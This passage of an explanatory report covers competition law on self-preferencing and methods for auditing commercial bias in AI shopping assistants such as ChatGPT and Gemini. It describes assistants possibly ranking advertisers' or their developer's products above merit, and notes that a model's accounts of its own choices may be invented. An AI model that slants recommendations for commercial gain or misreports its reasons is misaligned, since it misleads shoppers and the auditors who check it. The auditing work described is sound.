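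Some respondents also asked the CMA to define "objective", and it replied that the plain meaning was clear enough. The airline systems suggest otherwise, since a criterion can be objective and still favour the company that chose it. Transparency may help. Google must explain publicly how it ranks results and give at least 30 business days' notice of changes that websites can adapt to. If 50 publishers report problems with a significant change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

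The requirement does not cover Google's separate Gemini assistant, because the CMA doesn't count it as general search. OpenAttribution's *Fair Ranking CR*, a response to the CMA's consultation, warns that AI Mode is already more like Gemini than a results page and could change enough to fall outside the requirement. The CMA says the requirement will apply to further AI features within general search. But it covers only "organic search results" inside those features, and if the model recommends a Google phone from its training data, that recommendation may not count as a search result.

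The coverage of the main assistants is therefore uneven:

| Assistant | EU ban on self-preferencing | British fair-ranking requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Part of a designated service, but how the ban applies is under discussion | Covers unpaid results |
| Gemini as a separate assistant | Not among the eight Google services designated in 2023 | Not covered |
| Alexa for Shopping | Probably covered within Amazon's marketplace | Not covered |
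| ChatGPT | Applies only if the Commission designates it | Not covered |

### American law and the Amazon case

The United States has no general ban on self-preferencing. In January 2022 a Senate committee approved a bill to ban it for the largest platforms, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, but the full Senate never voted on it. A regulator or rival therefore has to use the Sherman Act of 1890 and show that a company with monopoly power gained or kept that power by excluding competitors. Favouring one's own product is usually lawful, and courts are reluctant to make even a monopolist help its rivals.

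Google's treatment of specialised search services shows how US law differs from European law. The FTC closed its investigation in January 2013, after concluding that Google could plausibly justify its changes to the results page as improvements for users. A group of states later argued that the design of the page harmed services such as Yelp and Expedia. In August 2023 a federal judge rejected that claim before trial because the states had not shown the necessary harm to competition. Under the DMA, the Commission could condemn similar conduct without showing harm to competition.

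The same judge did find in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, but he based this on the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. His remedies restrict exclusive deals, including those for the Gemini app, and require Google to share some data with competitors, but they don't require neutral rankings.

The FTC's case against Amazon deals more directly with product ranking. The FTC and a group of states sued in September 2023, alleging that Amazon illegally maintains monopolies over large online stores and over the services it sells to merchants. According to the complaint, Amazon looks for merchants that charge less on other websites and punishes them by removing their offers from the Buy Box or moving those offers far down the search results. This allegedly leads merchants to keep their prices high everywhere and prevents rival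 stores from attracting customers by charging lower fees. The alleged conduct matches Franck and Peitz's theory of a platform that uses its recommendations to protect its position as a gateway.

The complaint also alleges that Amazon fills its results with ads and ranks its own products above others that it knows to be better. But the FTC presents this mainly as a sign that Amazon can worsen its service without losing customers, rather than as a separate violation. Amazon replies that it doesn't feature uncompetitively priced offers because shoppers want low prices, and that the FTC would force it to promote worse deals.

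The judge let most of the case proceed in 2024 and scheduled the trial for February 2027. If the FTC wins, an AI shopping service with monopoly power could break American law by hiding sellers that charge less elsewhere. The result would be much less relevant to an assistant that simply prefers its developer's products. OpenAI's models can rank OpenAI's products higher than benchmark scores justify, but a rival would still have to prove that OpenAI held a monopoly and that the ranking helped maintain it.

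## Auditing the assistants that consumers use

Suppose the two-year-old headphone company asks ChatGPT for headphones under €150, and ChatGPT recommends a rival that advertises there. The company suspects that the advertising influenced the recommendation, but it has seen only one answer, and the next might be different. To substantiate this suspicion, an auditor would have to show that the rival appears more often than chance would explain, that this happens in the app shoppers use, and that better headphones are not the reason. Proving that money is the reason usually requires records that only OpenAI has.

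### An audit with shoppers' own questions

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. A language model flagged 3,432 messages that seemed to ask what to buy. The researchers used 593 of these to practise their labelling, then checked the other 2,839 by hand and confirmed that 2,528 did ask what to buy. For the audit, they chose 117 general questions about physical products and kept the original spelling. The median question was eight words long.

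Questions that researchers or marketers invent can differ from real users' questions in ways that affect the answer. For example, companies that track brands in AI answers often ask for the "top five" products, but Rand Fishkin says in the talk *Office Hours* (2026) that real users almost never ask for a specific number. Fishkin co-founded SparkToro, which produced the talk and sells audience research to marketers.

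Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question three times in each of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, their two APIs, and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview. They sent the requests from the Netherlands in September 2026. Each request to a chatbot app used a new browser session with no account or history. The researchers sent the same question to the API as soon as the app had answered, typically within 0.2 seconds, so changes in the search results were unlikely to explain any difference between the two answers. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 answers. Most of the missing answers were AI Overviews, which the researchers recovered for only 134 of 351 searches.

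| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a product that state a first-person preference | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers naming a product that call one "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap in products between repeats | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Overlap in cited websites between repeats | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Overlap in cited websites between app and API | 0.12 | 0.15 | not tested |

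Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared about as few products as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overviews answer did. An auditor who asked each assistant only once could therefore mistake random variation for a difference between the assistants. The gap in first-person preferences is far too large to be explained by random variation.

Repeating a question also uncovers more sources. ChatGPT cited an average of 2.7 websites per question after one request and 5.6 after three. ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to the same question had no cited website in common in 77% of comparisons. A good review on one site may therefore help a seller with only one of the two assistants.

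The researchers used a language model to label the answers and compared a sample of its labels with those of three people. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.78 for first-person preferences and 0.70 for calling a product "best". It was only 0.08 for whether an answer was an unranked list, and the researchers did not analyse that label. Checks like these matter because the choice of classifier can greatly change a result, as it did in the experiment with sponsored flights.

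The people who wrote the audit's questions were more interested in technology than the average shopper, and most wrote in English, so the answers don't represent what Dutch consumers see. Keeping the location fixed prevents differences between countries from being mistaken for differences between assistants, but an auditor who wants to know what consumers in Spain see has to ask from Spain. The audit used new sessions without an account, so it also excluded the effects of memory and past chats, which many users have switched on.

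### Why the API is a poor substitute for the app

Most of the experiments on brand preference and self-preferencing used APIs, which are cheaper and easier to control, but the table shows that API results can be a poor guide to the app. When the same request was repeated in the app, the sources overlapped by 26% for ChatGPT and 30% for Gemini. If the API worked in the same way as the app, their sources should overlap about as much. They overlapped by only 12.0% and 14.8%, even though the app and API requests were moments apart and the repeated app requests were hours apart. In 61% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43% of the Gemini pairs, the app and the API had no website in common.

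The APIs and apps also tend to cite different kinds of sources. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers' sites such as nvidia.com more often than the app did, while the app more often cited technology publications such as TechRadar. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its app to cite YouTube and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. An auditor who used only the API would greatly overestimate how often Gemini cites Reddit to shoppers.

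These figures concern sources, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not report how much the recommended products differed. They also could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same model, because ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model they are using.

Differences between the API and the app remain when web search is off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways on nine standard tests. They turned off web search where they could and otherwise told the model not to use it. The models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API and gave slightly more consistent answers. This gap was small but enough to change which model looked better. On one test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five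 points through the API but scored just below it in the app.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding published system prompts extracted from the apps and varying the randomness and reasoning settings. The prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average absolute difference in scores fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

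An auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results either, because the differences between the API and the chat app change with the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which compared answers to health questions, also found that several differences reversed when the GPT model changed.

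The API remains useful for experiments that require exact control of what the model reads. But a claim about what shoppers see needs at least a sample of answers from the app.

### Recording the sources

Each system discloses a different part of its search. ChatGPT's API lists all the pages that the search returned as well as those the answer cited, while Gemini's API lists only the sources it associates with the answer. AI Overviews show an average of 5.8 pages in the text and 7.2 in a separate panel. An auditor who compared ChatGPT's search results with Gemini's citations would conclude that ChatGPT consults far more pages, even if the only difference was that ChatGPT's list includes uncited pages.

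None of these lists shows which page led to a recommendation. Fishkin believes the model usually picks the brands first and then finds pages to support them. An auditor should therefore save every available list and state which one each figure comes from.

### Lists change more than brands' shares

SparkToro studied repetition with more answers per question, working with Gumshoe, a start-up that sells a service for tracking brands in AI answers. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that 600 volunteers put a dozen questions, copied word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search and collected 2,961 answers.

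The chance of getting the same list of brands twice from Google's AI Mode was about 1 in 124. For the same brands in the same order, it was about 1 in 1,429. Some of this variation may have come from the volunteers, who presumably used their own accounts from different places.

The share of answers that named a given brand was much steadier. When the volunteers asked ChatGPT about cancer hospitals, City of Hope appeared in 69 of 71 answers. On average across the questions, the three most frequently named brands appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 73% of Claude's and 68% of Google's.

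Real shoppers word their questions differently, so SparkToro also asked roughly 140 volunteers how they would ask for headphones for a relative who travels a lot. Their wording varied enormously. Gumshoe ran 142 of these questions on seven families of models, and each brand appeared about as often as when one question was repeated many times. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. An audit of a market with few serious competitors may therefore not have to reproduce every way of asking. When the volunteers asked for a design agency for a coffee shop, each name appeared much less often, in a market with thousands of sellers.

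A brand's position within a single answer is random, as Fishkin concludes, but the share of answers in which it comes first can be measured across a large set. Fishkin's advice that marketers ignore position therefore goes too far for large sets. City of Hope came first in about a third of the answers. If each answer had listed six hospitals in random order, it would have come first in about a sixth. When Rienecker and colleagues compared whole sets of answers instead of single ones, the order of brands barely changed.

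Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Gumshoe sells the tracking that the study partly supports, and SparkToro released a related feature the day before Fishkin's talk. But Fishkin had expected the study to show that such tracking was worthless.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose the headphone company wants to compare how often ChatGPT recommends its rival in regions with and without the rival's ads. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers to collect in each group:

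answers per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of answers that name the rival, and d is the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. This number gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

To detect a change of five percentage points when the rival appears in half the answers, an auditor needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,600 answers in each group. Detecting a two-point change takes 10,000 per group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had at most 351 answers from each assistant, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points. They could easily distinguish 79% from 7%, but a study of that size would probably miss a five-point advantage for advertisers.

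The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. ChatGPT might name Sony in nearly every answer about noisy trains and in few answers about running. If the two groups use different questions, the auditor has to multiply the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are, from 0 for no special similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose ρ is 0.3. With 20 answers per question, the factor is 6.7, so each group needs 10,720 answers to 536 questions. With three answers per question, the factor is 1.6, and 2,560 answers to about 850 questions are enough. New questions therefore add more information than further repeats. An auditor with only 80 questions could repeat them forever and never learn more than 267 independent answers would show.

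Asking both groups the same questions avoids much of this problem. A question that favours Sony does so in both groups, so its effect cancels out when the groups are compared. If advertising changed the answers to every question equally, about 1,120 answers per group would be enough in this example. But advertising's effect will probably vary between questions, so the auditor still needs a wide range of them.

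Gumshoe's guidance shows how a sample can look larger than it is. According to SparkToro, Gumshoe sends ten prompts, each phrased seven ways, to seven models, producing 490 answers per pass, and gives a margin of error of five percentage points for one pass and one point for 20 passes. These margins are about right if the answers are independent and pooled across all seven models. But only 70 answers in each pass come from ChatGPT, so the margin for ChatGPT alone is about 12 points after one pass. Repeating the same ten prompts also does little to show how ChatGPT would answer other prompts.

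Testing many brands at once creates false alarms. If an auditor compares 100 brands at the usual 5% threshold and advertising has no effect, about five will still appear to benefit. Wang and colleagues tightened their threshold to account for 63 comparisons.

Collecting the answers also takes time. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the apps, and at that pace 3,200 answers would take 64 hours. OpenAI could update the model during that time, so the auditor should alternate between the two groups instead of finishing one before starting the other.

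### Ruling out merit

A difference that isn't due to chance may still be deserved, because the rival's headphones could be better. Where official ratings or independent test results exist, the auditor can compare the recommendations with them, using the fairness measures described earlier. Otherwise, the auditor can paste several offers into the consumer app and change only the brand names, as in the name-swap tests researchers ran through APIs. This tests the app's model and hidden instructions but not its search, which may be the source of the rival's advantage.

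A comparison of regions with and without advertising includes the search and controls for merit, because the headphones are the same in both. It can't rule out every other cause, though. If the rival also discounts its headphones or sends them to local reviewers where it advertises, the assistant may have good reason to recommend them more often there.

The auditor also needs a list of possible sellers in advance, like the one Jack and colleagues used, to notice any that never appear in the answers. SparkToro knew that 11 dealers in greater Los Angeles sell Volvos, so it could see that two of them never appeared.

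### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders usually can't read the current system prompt, confirm which model produced an answer, or tell whether the developer is testing a new version on some users. They also can't see the logs of what millions of other shoppers received, or the contracts and commissions that might explain a pattern in the answers.

Auditors can't rely on an assistant's answers about itself. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT which model it was, the answer was gpt-5.6-luna, which they could not verify. SparkToro's *Never Ask an AI Tool How It Came Up with That Answer* (2025) explains that a model produces explanations of its own choices the way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words, and may invent instructions it never received. If ChatGPT denied that advertising had influenced its choice of headphones, the denial would not be evidence either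 way.

Developers can also make it hard to collect answers. Wang and colleagues warn that an app's terms of service may forbid automated questions, even for research, which could stop other researchers from repeating an audit.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act, Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The designation will let researchers request both publicly accessible and internal data. They ask the company directly for publicly accessible data and apply to a national regulator for internal data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

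Applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU. The headphone company couldn't apply, but a university could study whether advertising distorts product advice across the whole service. The detailed rules have been in force since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Examples in the rules of what researchers can request include data on recommendations, advertising prices and the results of tests that a company runs before launching a feature.

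Getting the data may take a long time, and OpenAI may have replaced the model by then. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator would probably handle the request. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the regulator assesses the application and sends the company a formal request, which the company can ask to have amended. The two sides may then go through mediation, and a company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may appeal. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hold back this kind of research.

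The route for public data is quicker in principle but fits chatbots poorly. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the route's basic purpose is to remove barriers to research, particularly those that platforms create. On that reading, OpenAI should not be able to use its terms of service to block a careful audit. But social media posts exist before a researcher looks for them, while ChatGPT writes an answer only when someone asks, so OpenAI could argue that answers nobody has requested yet are not publicly accessible data.

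*Challenges of Auditing* proposes a more direct solution for health advice, in which regulators would require developers to give researchers an API that runs the same system as the consumer product. A similar API for shopping would let researchers collect thousands of realistic answers without automating a browser. It would have to include the search, product feeds and memory that shoppers use, or it would have the same weakness as existing APIs.

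The Act also requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor could read system prompts and partnership contracts that academics are unlikely to see. However, the auditor checks whether OpenAI meets its duties under the Act, not whether ChatGPT recommends the right headphones. If OpenAI's risk assessment barely mentions commercial bias, the auditor might criticise the omission without measuring the bias. OpenAI also chooses the auditor and can remove confidential information from the published report. None of these duties applies to assistants that the Commission has not designated, such as Claude.

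### Evidence a regulator could use

An outside audit can show what an assistant does, while the developer's records are usually needed to show why:

| Suspicion | What outsiders can measure | What the developer's records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising affects unpaid answers | How often the brand appears in regions with and without its ads | Whether advertising data reaches the model, and whether managers considered ad revenue before changing it |
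| A seller secretly pays for a better place | A rise in the seller's share of answers that price and quality don't explain | The contract and the payments |
| The assistant favours its developer's products | Their rank against identical offers under other names, compared with unaffiliated models | Instructions, training data and built-in connections |
| The assistant makes false claims about products | Saved answers, with the true price or specification at that moment | How many users saw the claim, and when the developer learned of it |

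The evidence a regulator needs depends on the law it is enforcing. To enforce the EU's ban on undisclosed paid ranking, an authority needs evidence that a seller paid for a higher place, so one contract could be stronger evidence than thousands of the assistant's answers. The answers are useful earlier in an investigation, because they give the authority a reason to demand the contract. Van de Kerkhof (2025) notes in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that authorities have their own power to request data under the Digital Services Act, separate from the researchers' route.

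A regulator can't rerun an audit on a model that no longer exists, so the auditor has to preserve the evidence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saved screenshots, the page as the user would see it, and the data that passed between the browser and the service. A complete file would also include the time, location, account type and every answer, not only the answers that support the suspicion. The auditor should fix the questions and scoring rules in advance. Otherwise OpenAI could reply that the headphone company had tried hundreds of questions and reported only the few that most favored its rival.
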